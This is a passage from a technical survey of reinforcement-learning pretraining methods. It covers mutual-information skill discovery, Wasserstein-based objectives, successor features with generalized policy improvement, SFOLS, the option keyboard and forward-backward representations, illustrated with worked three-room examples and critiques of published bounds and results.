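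A low cost doesn't imply a high return. Suppose an agent starts from m and receives a reward of 0.5 in B and 1 in C. Adaptation raises its return from 0.33 to only 0.45, because adapting further would add more to the cost than to the return. The agent would have done better to run the best of its three skills, which returns 0.5. If all rewards are ten times larger, the gain from adapting further exceeds the added cost, and the agent gets 6.96 out of a possible 7.

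### How realistic is the adaptation?

In the theorem, the agent moves directly from one state occupancy to another. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a change by its effect on a probability distribution, here the distribution over states. A real agent changes the weights of a network and sees only afterwards which states it visits. It would probably have to explore the environment again to learn how the weights affect those states. Eysenbach and colleagues call their procedure idealized and suggest designing skills for more realistic ones, like those in meta-learning (covered in a later section).

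They also assume that the network can represent every policy. If it can't, the achievable set may have holes or split into separate pieces, and they leave open how this would affect the skills and their average.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the maximum. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott et al., 2020) shows why practical methods may not come close. These methods estimate the mutual information from states that the agent already visits. With N equally likely skills, the agent gets a reward of log N (2.3 for ten skills) for reaching a familiar state that identifies its skill with certainty. It gets 0 for reaching a state it has never seen, because the discriminator has not learned to associate that state with any particular skill. The agent is therefore rewarded more for returning to familiar states than for exploring.

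In a simulated maze with narrow passages, most skills from these methods took the agent to different parts of the first room, but no farther than a network with random weights did. Campos and colleagues' method, EDL, explores first, then divides the states it found among the skills, then trains a policy to reach each skill's states. It uses the same mutual-information objective, but its skills covered much more of the maze. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) raises a related concern, that skills can be easy to tell apart without taking the agent far from the start.

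Fixing the skills' probabilities in advance, as many algorithms do, also weakens the guarantee. In the case above with two copies of action 2, the skills spend on average 0.375 of their time in A, 0.5 in B and 0.125 in C. The worst-case cost for this average is 0.981, compared with 0.811 for the best probabilities.

### Starting from one skill

In most practical methods, the agent starts from one skill rather than the average and continues training it on the task's reward (*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, 2025). Yang and colleagues therefore argue that the theorem explains little about why these methods work. They ask instead how far the best policy for a task can be from the nearest skill.

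Yang and colleagues measure KL divergence in the opposite direction from Eysenbach and colleagues. In the three-room example, the divergence for adapting from action 2 to action 4 is 0.51 nats in Yang and colleagues' direction but infinite in the other, because action 2 never visits room C.

For each skill, Yang and colleagues calculate how much information the visited state gives about whether that skill is running, and they call the lowest of these values LSEPIN. Several sets of skills may have the same maximum mutual information. LSEPIN helps choose between them because it is low if any skill is rare or resembles the others. If two such sets share a skill, the set whose states give more information about that skill has a lower upper bound on the amount of adaptation needed for the tasks farthest from that skill. Relating LSEPIN itself to the worst case over all tasks requires further assumptions,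 such as that the best policies for later tasks are all equally far from the average. LSEPIN still can't add a vertex that is too close to the average, such as action 4.

### Reaching more vertices with Wasserstein distance

Yang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance to reach those vertices. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose rooms A, B and C lie in a row, one unit apart. Turning action 2's distribution into action 4's moves a probability of 0.4 from B to C, so the distance between them is 0.4. Wasserstein distance is the same in both directions, and it stays finite even if the two policies have no states in common.

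Their first objective, WSEP, sums the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of skills. It doesn't compare skills with their average, so a vertex close to the average can still be learned. In the three-state environment described above, WSEP favors learning all three vertices, while maximizing mutual information yields only two.

But a large total distance doesn't guarantee that the skills are all different. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that WSEP can miss vertices, and the three rooms in a row are an example. Counting each pair once, four different actions have a total distance of 5.4, while two copies of action 1 and two of action 4 have 5.6. An agent that maximizes WSEP with four skills would therefore learn only two actions.

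Yang and colleagues also bound the average distance from each missing vertex to the nearest skill. The printed bound can't be right, because for actions 1 to 3 in the row of rooms it is −1.2, and a distance can't be negative. It multiplies WSEP by the number of skills minus one, a factor that doesn't appear in the proof. Without that factor the bound is 0.8, and the true value is 0.4. Even with the corrected bound, more distance between skills isn't always better. In an environment that is a long line, maximizing WSEP would send two skills to opposite ends, where they may be far from every realistic task.

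Their second method, PWSEP, learns skills one at a time and does reach every vertex in theory. Each new skill maximizes its Wasserstein distance from the nearest mixture of the earlier ones. Suppose the agent has learned actions 1, 2 and 3. Every mixture of these spends at least as much time in A as in C, whereas action 4 visits C but never A. Action 4's distance from the nearest mixture is 0.4, so the agent learns it next. Every achievable occupancy is then a mixture of learned skills, so all distances are zero and the algorithm stops.

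The general proof works the same way. A vertex the agent has already learned is at distance zero, while one it hasn't learned is at a positive distance because it can't be a mixture of other policies. Because the distance is convex, it reaches its maximum at a vertex. The agent therefore learns one new vertex each round, and all |V| vertices in |V| rounds. Yang and colleagues assume a strictly convex version of Wasserstein distance for this proof, and describe a workaround for ties in which a whole face of the achievable set is equally far away.

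PWSEP solves the vertex discovery problem in principle, but at the size above it could need a trillion rounds. Each round is also harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, where the objective is linear, because the agent has to find the global maximum of a convex function that may have many local maxima. An earlier method, from *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022), can also find every vertex if it uses as many features as there are states, but Yang and colleagues note that it may learn more policies than there are vertices. The next section covers this method with other policy sets for linear rewards.

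### What the experiments support

Yang and colleagues call their contribution mainly theoretical, and their experiments are small. In a maze, an agent trained with WSEP learned skills about twice as far apart as those of an agent trained to maximize mutual information (30.9 against 15.3). Its estimated mutual information was also higher (1,090 against 788). The mutual-information agent may have been far from the maximum of its own objective, or the gap may come from the estimate, which uses distances between sampled states and so favors skills that are spread out.

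PWSEP's skills were slightly farther apart, at 31.6. Its last skill moved away from the others instead of entering a branch of the maze that no skill had visited. Yang and colleagues suspect that a local maximum caused this.

Yang and colleagues measured performance on later tasks in only one experiment, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to given positions. They compared three agents: an untrained one, one trained with mutual information and LSEPIN, and one trained with DADS, another mutual-information method. Task performance had a correlation of 0.95 with LSEPIN, 0.93 with WSEP and 0.92 with mutual information itself. Three agents are too few to distinguish between these correlations. None of the agents was trained with WSEP or PWSEP, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that skills from either method make later tasks easier.

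Wasserstein distance also requires a choice of distance between states. Physical distance is a natural choice for a robot's position but is hard to define for camera images. METRA avoids this choice by learning a representation in which two states are never farther apart than the number of steps between them. According to *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), METRA then rewards each skill for moving in its own direction through this representation. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists similar methods that base the distance on how controllable states are or on language descriptions.

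*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) credits these newer distance-based methods, along with some contrastive ones, with better transfer to later tasks. That evidence covers only the tasks people tested and doesn't show that the methods reach every vertex. Researchers also still use mutual information. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on a mutual-information method that explicitly rewards visiting a wide variety of states, and cites that method's leading results on the standard URLB benchmark.

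Yang and colleagues consider that benchmark a poor test of the plain objective. Its tasks include walking, running and flipping, which require a particular sequence of movements, while plain mutual-information learning mostly divides the states among the skills. On these tasks, methods that only explore had beaten the earlier mutual-information methods by a wide margin.

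## Building a set of policies that covers every linear reward

Skills that maximize mutual information leave out policies that are optimal for some rewards. An agent can learn these missing policies by carefully choosing the rewards it practices on, if it knows the form of the later reward. The usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The designer supplies the features before pretraining, and the weights w become known afterwards. The agent stores each policy with its successor features, which give the policy's Q-values under any new weights.

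### Combining stored policies

The simplest way to use a stored set is to compute every policy's return under the new weights and run the best one. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, call this the set-max policy. Generalized policy improvement (GPI), which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a fresh choice in every state:

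π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the Q-value of stored policy i under the new weights. The GPI policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state. To see why, suppose the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy, then follows that policy. Switching in the next state to the action and policy with the highest Q-value there can't lower the return, and neither can doing the same in every later state, as GPI does.

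If the estimated Q-values are off by up to ε, the GPI policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9 and 200ε for γ = 0.99.

GPI can beat every stored policy and still not be optimal. Suppose the three-room example has a lobby in front of the hub, from which the agent can enter the hub or go to a fourth room, D. The reward is 0.5 in B, 1 in C and 0.6 in D. The three stored policies all enter the hub and then take actions 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Ignoring the extra step, the best of them returns 0.5. GPI goes to D because it compares 0.6 for D with 0.5 for the hub. The optimal policy enters the hub, takes action 4 and gets 0.7. GPI would also take action 4 in the hub, but from the lobby it values the hub by what the stored policies would do there. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) shows that the GPI policy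 is optimal if, for every state and action, its true Q-value is no higher than the best stored policy's.

Barreto and colleagues also bound the regret when each stored policy is optimal for some weights wⱼ. From any state it is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. An agent should therefore do well on a task close to one it has practised. The bound can be very loose, though. If the agent has practised going to each of the three rooms and then gets a reward of 0.5 in B and 1 in C, the nearest practised weights are 0.5 away. For γ = 0.9 the bound is 10, as much as an agent could earn by collecting a reward of 1 forever. The set-max policy really loses 1.8.

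In experiments, a simulated robot arm that trained on four of twelve targets also got better at reaching the other eight. In a navigation task whose rewards changed 250 times, GPI with successor features achieved more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies.

### The regret that each missing policy leaves

In the three-room example without the lobby, GPI needs only one stored policy, because the agent makes a single decision and the Q-values for the hub already cover all four actions. The set-max policy does depend on what the agent has stored. With rewards between 0 and 1, its worst-case regret falls as follows:

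| Stored actions | Worst reward in A, B, C | Best stored return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Any | Equal to the best possible | – | 0 |

*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) proves that, for weights between −1 and 1, the worst-case regret is the distance from the farthest achievable outcome to the nearest mixture of stored ones, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. Action 4 gives time shares of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 in the three rooms. The nearest mixture of the first three actions gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which is a distance of 0.4. Rewards from 0 to 1 span half the range, so the regret is half that distance, or 0.2. The distance can be measured to a mixture even though the agent runs only one policy, because for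 any given reward the best stored policy does at least as well as any mixture.

A designer who tested the set only on extreme rewards would miss this regret. With actions 1, 2 and 3 stored, the agent is optimal for all eight rewards that give each room either 0 or 1. Yang gives a similar two-feature example, in which the stored set contains an optimal policy at every corner of the range of weights but has a regret of 1 at a point between them.

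### Training for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues build the set by looking for the reward on which it does worst:

1. Train a policy for random weights.
2. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one for which the best stored policy has the lowest return. This is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly.
3. Train a policy for that reward.
4. If the new policy returns more on it than the stored ones do, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

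Every added policy strictly raises the worst-case return. When the procedure stops, the optimal policy for the current worst reward does no better on that reward than the stored set, so no other set, however large, could have a higher worst-case return.

But a low return doesn't imply a high regret, because on some rewards every policy does badly. Suppose the agent has stored actions 1 and 2. The worst reward is then −0.71 in rooms A and B and 0 in room C, which gives a return of −0.71. Action 3 returns −0.35 on this reward, so the agent adds it. The worst reward is now −0.58 in every room. Every policy returns −0.58 on it, so the procedure stops without adding action 4, which leaves a regret of 0.2 on the reward in the table.

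Zahavy and colleagues prove that no set of policies can do better than −1/√d when the features are shares of time that add up to one. With three rooms, this limit is −0.58. Actions 2 and 3 alone reach it, even though they lose 0.5 if only A has a reward. If the weights had to lie between 0 and 1, the worst reward would be zero everywhere, and the procedure would stop after its first policy.

The method can still choose useful practice tasks. In a grid world with collectible items, the researchers tested its policies on 500 random rewards. It needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1, while practising one feature at a time needed seven and practising random rewards needed nine. On six simulated bodies, with rewards linear in positions and velocities, it also found a variety of gaits and postures.

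### Visiting corner weights

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, instead look for weights where the stored policies have regret. Their algorithm, SFOLS, considers weights that are nonnegative and add up to one. With two features, the weights are w and 1 − w, and each policy's return plotted against w is a straight line. The best return among the stored policies at each w is the upper edge of these lines, and a corner weight is a value of w where that edge bends or ends.

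The largest regret is always at a corner weight. Between two neighboring corners, the best stored return is a straight line. The optimal return is the maximum over all policies' lines, so it is convex. The gap between them is then convex too, and is largest at one end. The same reasoning works with more features. SFOLS uses it as follows:

1. Train a policy for each feature by itself.
2. Compute the corner weights of the stored set.
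3. For each untested corner, compute the highest return that the optimal returns found so far would allow. Train a policy at the corner where this leaves the most room for improvement.
4. If the policy is new, add it and recompute the corners. Stop when every corner has had its turn.

The stored policies then form a convex coverage set (CCS), which contains an optimal policy for every allowed weight vector. Both the set-max policy and GPI are optimal on such a set. If the designer stops early, once no untested corner could give an improvement above ε, the worst-case regret is at most ε. These guarantees assume that training finds an optimal policy for each task. If it finds only nearly optimal ones, the final set is nearly optimal to the same degree.

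In the three-room example, step 1 produces actions 1, 2 and 3. One corner weight of this set is 0 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. This is the worst reward from the table, rescaled so that its weights add up to one, and training on it produces action 4. The remaining corners produce no new actions, so SFOLS stops with all four.

Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid where a submarine collects one of ten treasures and the reward trades off treasure value against travel time. Each treasure has a policy that is optimal for some weights. After three iterations, GPI could produce all ten policies from three stored ones, though the stored set was not complete until iteration 13. The method of Zahavy and colleagues stopped early with a suboptimal set. In a larger grid with three types of object, that method was ahead for the first five iterations and then stopped improving,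 while SFOLS continued to improve. With a simulated arm and four targets, SFOLS solved the problem in five iterations, and the competing methods had not matched it after three times as many.

The restriction to nonnegative weights matters more than the paper suggests. The paper justifies it by noting that rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but rescaling can't make a negative weight positive. Suppose the only features are "in A" and "in B". Actions 1 and 2 cover every nonnegative weighting, but if both weights are −1, action 3 is better than either. Yang describes fixing this for features that are always 0 or 1 by adding the opposite of each feature ("not in A"). A penalty on a feature is then the same as a reward on its opposite, up to a constant, but the number of features doubles.

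### How large a complete set becomes

Yang proves that the smallest complete set has one policy for each vertex of the achievable set projected onto the features, and that randomized policies can't reduce this number. If an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices and each has its own feature, there are 2²⁰ vertices, or about a million. Even with only two features, the number of vertices can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the environment. SFOLS also has to visit the corner weights, whose number generally grows exponentially with the number of features.

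One way around this is to store less and plan later. In the 20-choice example, Yang's approach needs to keep only one first action, as long as the agent can plan the rest once it knows the reward. Planning requires a model, and finding the smallest sufficient list of first actions is NP-complete even with two features. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, instead represent the successor features of all policies as a convex set, from which the agent can get an optimal policy for any weights. They compute this set exactly only in small, known environments and say their implementation doesn't scale.

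The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle than storage. When every later reward is a mixture of m known rewards, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) gives a sample bound of order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound grows only logarithmically with m, but it assumes that the agent can sample transitions from any state and action.

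In practice, people often use far fewer policies than a complete set would need. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) measures how far mixtures of a few base policies are from the target behavior for different weights. On a simulated hopping robot, going from three selected policies to fifteen reduced the average error from 0.443 to 0.231. With three policies the method learned itself, the error was 1.33, so the choice of policies affected the error more than the number of policies did.

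### Fewer policies with an option keyboard

The option keyboard extends GPI by letting the weights change from state to state. A second policy, the meta-policy, maps the state and the task to a weight vector, which GPI treats as the true weights. In the lobby example, the meta-policy can put all the weight on C while the agent is in the lobby. GPI then values the hub at 0.5 and D at 0, so it enters the hub. There the meta-policy switches to the true weights, and GPI takes action 4 for a return of 0.7.

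*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) works out which base policies such an agent should learn. Its algorithm, OKB, starts with one policy and trains the meta-policy on corner weights. It then looks for a task on which some action would beat anything the keyboard can currently express, trains a base policy for that task, and repeats. When no such task remains, the keyboard is optimal for every linear reward with nonnegative weights, and it needs no more base policies than a CCS contains.

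"No more" does not specify how many policies OKB saves. The saving is also only in base policies, not in tasks, because the meta-policy must still train on corner weights. Experiments suggest that the saving can be large. In Minecart, a mining problem with three features, OKB came close to the best possible return with two or three base policies. With a robot arm that had to move a block, OKB's lead over SFOLS grew as the number of features rose from two to eight, even though OKB spent half of its training budget on the meta-policy. But its lead over a version that picked training tasks at random shrank as features were added. With many features, the keyboard may be flexible enough that the choice of base policies matters less.

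### When the reward is not a weighted sum

Suppose a robot's only feature is its speed. The fastest and the slowest policy together cover every linear reward, but neither does well if the reward is for walking at 1 m/s. You can't tell from the successor features which policies would do well, because a robot that averages 1 m/s might be standing half the time and running at 2 m/s the other half. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this dependence on features chosen in advance as a main limitation of the approach.

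If the true reward is always within δ of some weighted sum of the features, an agent that is optimal for that sum has a regret of at most 2δ per step. For larger departures from linearity, the designer can add features. A penalty of (v − 1)² equals v² − 2v + 1, so it becomes linear once v² and a constant are features too. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts how often the agent will encounter each combination of feature values, which lets GPI evaluate stored policies for any function of the features. But six features with ten levels each have a million combinations, and there may still be no stored policy that does well on the new reward.

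The option keyboard can handle some nonlinear rewards with the policies it already has. Alegre and colleagues prove that it can express the optimal policy whenever that policy switches, depending on the state, between policies that are optimal for linear rewards. For example, a robot could hold a speed of 1 m/s by following the fastest policy when it is too slow and the slowest when it is too fast. The agent has to train a new meta-policy for such a reward, so this is no longer zero-shot. In one test, an agent had to collect all items of one type before touching the other. OKB learned to do this, while a standard agent trained from scratch failed.

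GPI also depends on conditions unrelated to the reward. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) names two of them, fixed environment dynamics and a single decision maker. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski and Jonsson, 2026) bounds how much GPI loses as the transition probabilities move away from those in training. If someone locks the door to room C after pretraining, the stored successor features still count visits to C, so GPI keeps choosing action 3 for a reward the agent can no longer reach.

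## Learning one representation for all rewards: successor features and forward-backward methods

A complete policy set can contain millions of policies, too many to train and store separately. An agent can instead train one neural network that takes a task vector z as an extra input and produces a different policy for each z. Forward-backward (FB) representations take this approach. If the representation is exact, a theorem guarantees an optimal policy for every bounded reward, not just for weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Later work shows what exactness requires and what an agent loses without it.

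### One network for every weighting

Universal successor features, which Touati and Ollivier credit to Borsa and colleagues (2018), keep the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, φ(s, a)·w. Here the weights w serve as the task vector. A network ψ(s, a, w) predicts the successor features of a policy π_w, which in turn picks its actions using that prediction:

π_w(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w)·w

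In training, the agent draws weights at random and adjusts ψ until it satisfies

ψ(s, a, w) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′, π_w(s′), w)].

Di Ventura and colleagues call this kind of training "pseudo reward-free" because the agent learns from random rewards that carry no information about the downstream reward.

If training succeeds and the reward is φ·w, then ψ(s, a, w)·w is the true Q-value of π_w, and π_w takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Such a policy is optimal, because changing its actions in any set of states can't improve it. This holds for every w, so there is an optimal π_w for every reward in the span of the features, meaning every weighted sum of them, including those with negative weights.

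If the reward lies outside the span, the agent can fit the weights by least squares and run the policy for the fitted reward. In the three-room example, take the features "in A" and "in B" and a reward of 0.5 in B and 1 in C. The best fit keeps the 0.5 in B and sets the reward in C to zero. The agent takes action 2 and gets 0.5, 0.2 less than action 4 would have returned. A better network wouldn't help, because the fit discards the reward in C before the network receives the task.

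### Learning the features too

FB representations remove the need to choose features. The agent learns a forward function F(s, a, z) and a backward function B(s, a), each of which outputs d numbers. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the training data that consists of the pair (s, a), and let M_z be the successor measure of policy π_z. An exact FB representation satisfies two conditions for every task vector z:

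π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z

M_z(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

Roughly, F describes where the agent will go from a state and B describes how a state can be reached. F·B has to match the successor measure's density, which is M_z divided by μ.

The theorem follows in a few lines. Multiplying a successor measure by a reward gives Q-values, so for any reward r the Q-value of π_z is

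Σ M_z(s, a, s′, a′) r(s′, a′) = F(s, a, z)·Σ μ(s′, a′) B(s′, a′) r(s′, a′) = F(s, a, z)·E[r·B],

where E is the average over the training data. This holds for every z. Now choose z = E[r·B]. The Q-value of π_z becomes F(s, a, z)·z, which is exactly what π_z maximizes. As before, a policy that is greedy for its own Q-values is optimal. Nothing in the argument restricts r, apart from being bounded.

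The second condition does restrict the data. If the agent has never seen room C, μ is zero there, and the equation can hold only if no policy visits C.

An exact representation for the three rooms needs three dimensions, leaving out the hub, which carries no reward. Let B(A) be 1/μ(A) in the first coordinate and zero in the others, and treat B and C the same way. The task vector E[r·B] then consists simply of the three rewards. At γ = 0.9, F lists the expected discounted time in each room:

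| Action | F | F·z for rewards 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 9, 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5, 0, 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0, 5.4, 3.6 | **6.3** |

The agent takes action 4. F doesn't depend on z in this table because the agent makes only one choice. In the version with a lobby, F for entering the hub would have to depend on z, since z determines what the agent does there.

Because F depends on z, an FB agent can combine goals in ways that adding Q-values can't. The task vector for "reach either of two places" is the sum of the vectors for the two places, but the Q-values for the combined task are not the sum of the Q-values for each place. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, agents went to the closer of two goals and avoided forbidden areas whose vectors were subtracted from the task vector, all without further training.

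FB is closely related to universal successor features, but in FB the agent also learns B. Touati and Ollivier prove that if B is instead fixed in advance and the agent learns F perfectly, each policy is optimal for the best fit to the reward in the span of B.

A designer who knows that rewards will depend only on, say, position can feed B the position alone. The agent can then handle any reward that is a function of position, linear or not. In a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the state consisted of four screen images, but the agent could reach only 148 positions, so in principle 148 dimensions, one per position, are enough for every reward based on position.

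### The training loop

The training loss comes from a simple recursion. The time an agent will spend in a pair (s′, a′) is 1 if it is there now, plus γ times the time it will spend there from the next step on. Touati and Ollivier turn this into the loss

L = ½ E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) − γ F̄(s₁, a₁, z)·B̄(s′, a′))²] − E[F(s, a, z)·B(s, a)].

Here s₁ is the state that followed (s, a) in the data, a₁ is the action π_z takes in s₁, and (s′, a′) is an unrelated pair drawn from the data. F̄ and B̄ are copies of the two networks, updated slowly to keep the target from changing too fast.

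The last term accounts for the visit the agent is making now. A random draw from a large dataset almost never matches the current pair, so relying on matches would give almost no signal. In the expanded squared error, however, μ cancels, so the average contribution of the match is exactly F(s, a, z)·B(s, a), which the agent can compute for every transition without knowing μ.

One round of training goes as follows:

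1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s₁), an independent batch of pairs (s′, a′), and a batch of random task vectors z.
2. For each z, compute the next action from F̄. In practice, the agent uses a softmax, which gives better actions higher probability instead of always taking the best one.
3. Change F and B slightly to reduce L. Add a penalty that keeps the coordinates of B uncorrelated and of equal size.
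4. Move F̄ and B̄ a little towards F and B.

The penalty in step 3 is there because many pairs of functions give the same products. Doubling F and halving B, for example, changes nothing in F·B. The agent can work from a fixed dataset, or collect new data between rounds by running π_z for random z. Each transition can serve for any number of task vectors, so practising more tasks doesn't use up more data. (Which task vectors to practise on is a question for the next section.)

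### How errors reduce the return

A trained network only approximates the successor measure. Suppose that for the task vector of a given reward, F·B differs from the true density by at most ε on average over the data, whichever state and action the agent starts from. Touati and Ollivier prove that the regret is then at most

3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ),

where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute value of the reward. The 3 comes from two errors. The predicted Q-values differ from the policy's true ones by at most ε‖r‖, and from the optimal ones by at most 2ε‖r‖/(1 − γ). The sum is no larger than the bound.

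With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the agent loses at most 3 out of a possible 100. This guarantee requires F·B to be very accurate. The discounted time in all pairs adds up to 100, so the density averages 100 over the data, and an average error of 0.01 is only 0.01% of that. If F·B is off by 1% on average, ε is 1 and the bound is 300, three times the highest possible return.

The real loss may be far smaller. A finer version of the result shows that regret depends on the errors for state-action pairs just one step away from the optimal path, so large errors elsewhere may do no harm. But nobody knows that path before the task arrives. The agent can't determine ε from its training loss either, because the loss measures consistency with its own earlier predictions. For continuous states, the density has an infinite spike at the current state, so the bound above doesn't apply.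 Touati and Ollivier prove a similar bound for rewards that change gradually from state to state.

### How many dimensions "all rewards" takes

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation of a finite environment needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Written as a matrix, the successor measure is the inverse of I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy. Because it is an inverse, it has full rank, |S × A|. The product of F and B has rank at most d, the dimension of the representation, so it can't equal the successor measure when d is smaller than |S × A|.

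Touati and Ollivier had already shown that |S × A| dimensions are enough, so the threshold is exact. It is 40 for ten states and four actions, and infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. But the agents in these papers use only between 25 and a few hundred dimensions.

An agent can choose the best action without predicting every value exactly. Touati and Ollivier also consider adding a term that doesn't depend on the action, so that F·B only has to capture the differences between actions. In the three-room example, this removes one dimension. The times in the rooms always add up to 9, so the times in A and B determine the time in C. The agent therefore needs only the rewards in A and B relative to C, which are −1 and −0.5 for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Actions 1 to 4 then score −9, −4.5, −4.5 and −2.7, and the agent correctly takes action 4. The hand-picked features "in A" and "in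 B" also gave two numbers but lost 0.2, because the fit dropped the reward in C instead of subtracting it. In larger environments, the extra term may remove no more than this one dimension.

A few dimensions can cover many goals. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of cells in which the agent can step left, step right or stay. Two dimensions are enough to reach any single cell, however long the ring. B maps each cell to a point on a unit circle, and F maps each state and action to the point for the next cell. F·z is then the cosine of the angle between the next cell and the goal, so it is highest for the action that leaves the agent closest to the goal.

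They are not enough for all rewards on the ring, though. Here is what the same two dimensions do with eight cells, numbered 0 to 7:

| Reward of 1 in | Where z points | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | Cell 0 | Goes to cell 0 and stays |
| Cells 0 and 2 | Cell 1 | Stays in cell 1, where there is no reward |
| Cells 0 and 4 | Nowhere, since z = 0 | Rates all actions equally |

The last row illustrates a general problem. Whenever d is below |S × A|, some nonzero reward has a task vector of zero, so the agent predicts a value of zero for it everywhere, whatever the true values are. The errors in predicted values can be arbitrarily large, as Zheng and colleagues conclude, but only because such a reward can be multiplied by any number. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the error is at most 1/(1 − γ). A more important problem is that the agent may miss all the reward it could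 have earned, as in the third row.

A d-dimensional representation is guaranteed to yield optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, as Touati and colleagues concluded in 2023. It can also yield optimal policies for other rewards, like the single goals on a long ring, but this depends on the environment.

Touati and Ollivier expect the trained networks to keep rewards that vary slowly across the environment and to blur local detail, though they have no rigorous proof. Their experiments are consistent with this. In a grid maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, and a heat map of its values was visibly sharper at d = 75. In Ms. Pac-Man and on a simulated robot arm, success in reaching goals rose with d, and the best FB agents matched agents trained specifically for reaching goals. Those numerical comparisons all used single goals, which are a small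 part of all rewards.

### Whether training converges

Even with enough dimensions, the agent has to find the right F and B. When an agent learns the values of one fixed policy, each round of exact updates multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single answer. But an FB agent's policies change along with F, so its target changes while it learns.

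Zheng and colleagues show that this breaks the usual proof. Swapping the first two coordinates of both F and B in the exact representation of the three rooms leaves every product F·B the same, so the distance between the old and new estimates is zero. But the task vector (1, 0, 0) now sends the agent to B instead of A. In an environment with more than one decision, the two versions would predict different later visits for the same z. An update can therefore turn a distance of zero into a positive one, which is impossible for a process that shrinks distances. This doesn't prove that FB training fails to converge, and Zheng and colleagues describe its convergence as an open problem.

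They also tested it in an environment with three states and three actions. They gave the agent nine dimensions, enough for an exact representation, and computed the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples. After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in the density had levelled off at about 0.04. Doubling a reward and adding a constant should double the optimal Q-values and shift them by a constant, but the agent's predictions didn't quite do so. The agent failed in the same way with other learning rates, another network design, the sampled loss and a second environment with five states.

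The errors were small, however, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 between the agent's policies and the optimal ones. Some of the error may also come from the network itself rather than from the moving target. An exact F jumps wherever a tiny change in z switches the best action, and a continuous network can only approximate a jump. So the experiment shows that FB training didn't reach the exact solution in an easy case, but not that the resulting behavior was bad.

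### Improving the data's policy by one step

Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler method, one-step FB, whose target is fixed. The agent learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. During training, F no longer receives z as an input, and the next action a₁ comes from the dataset instead of from π_z. Once it has the reward, the agent again computes z = E[r·B] and picks the action with the highest F(s, a)·z.

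In the three-state environment, all of one-step FB's errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues report errors 10⁵ times smaller than FB's. But FB had to predict the visits of a different policy for every z, while one-step FB had to fit only one table of numbers that never changed.

A comparison on harder tasks is therefore more informative. Across ten simulated domains, the paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance, while its results section says 1.4 times, which matches the average of the ten ratios between the scores. Much of the gain came from a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645 out of 1,000. One-step FB did worse than FB in two domains, a two-legged walker and a maze with teleporters. (A later section deals with how far such benchmarks can be trusted.)

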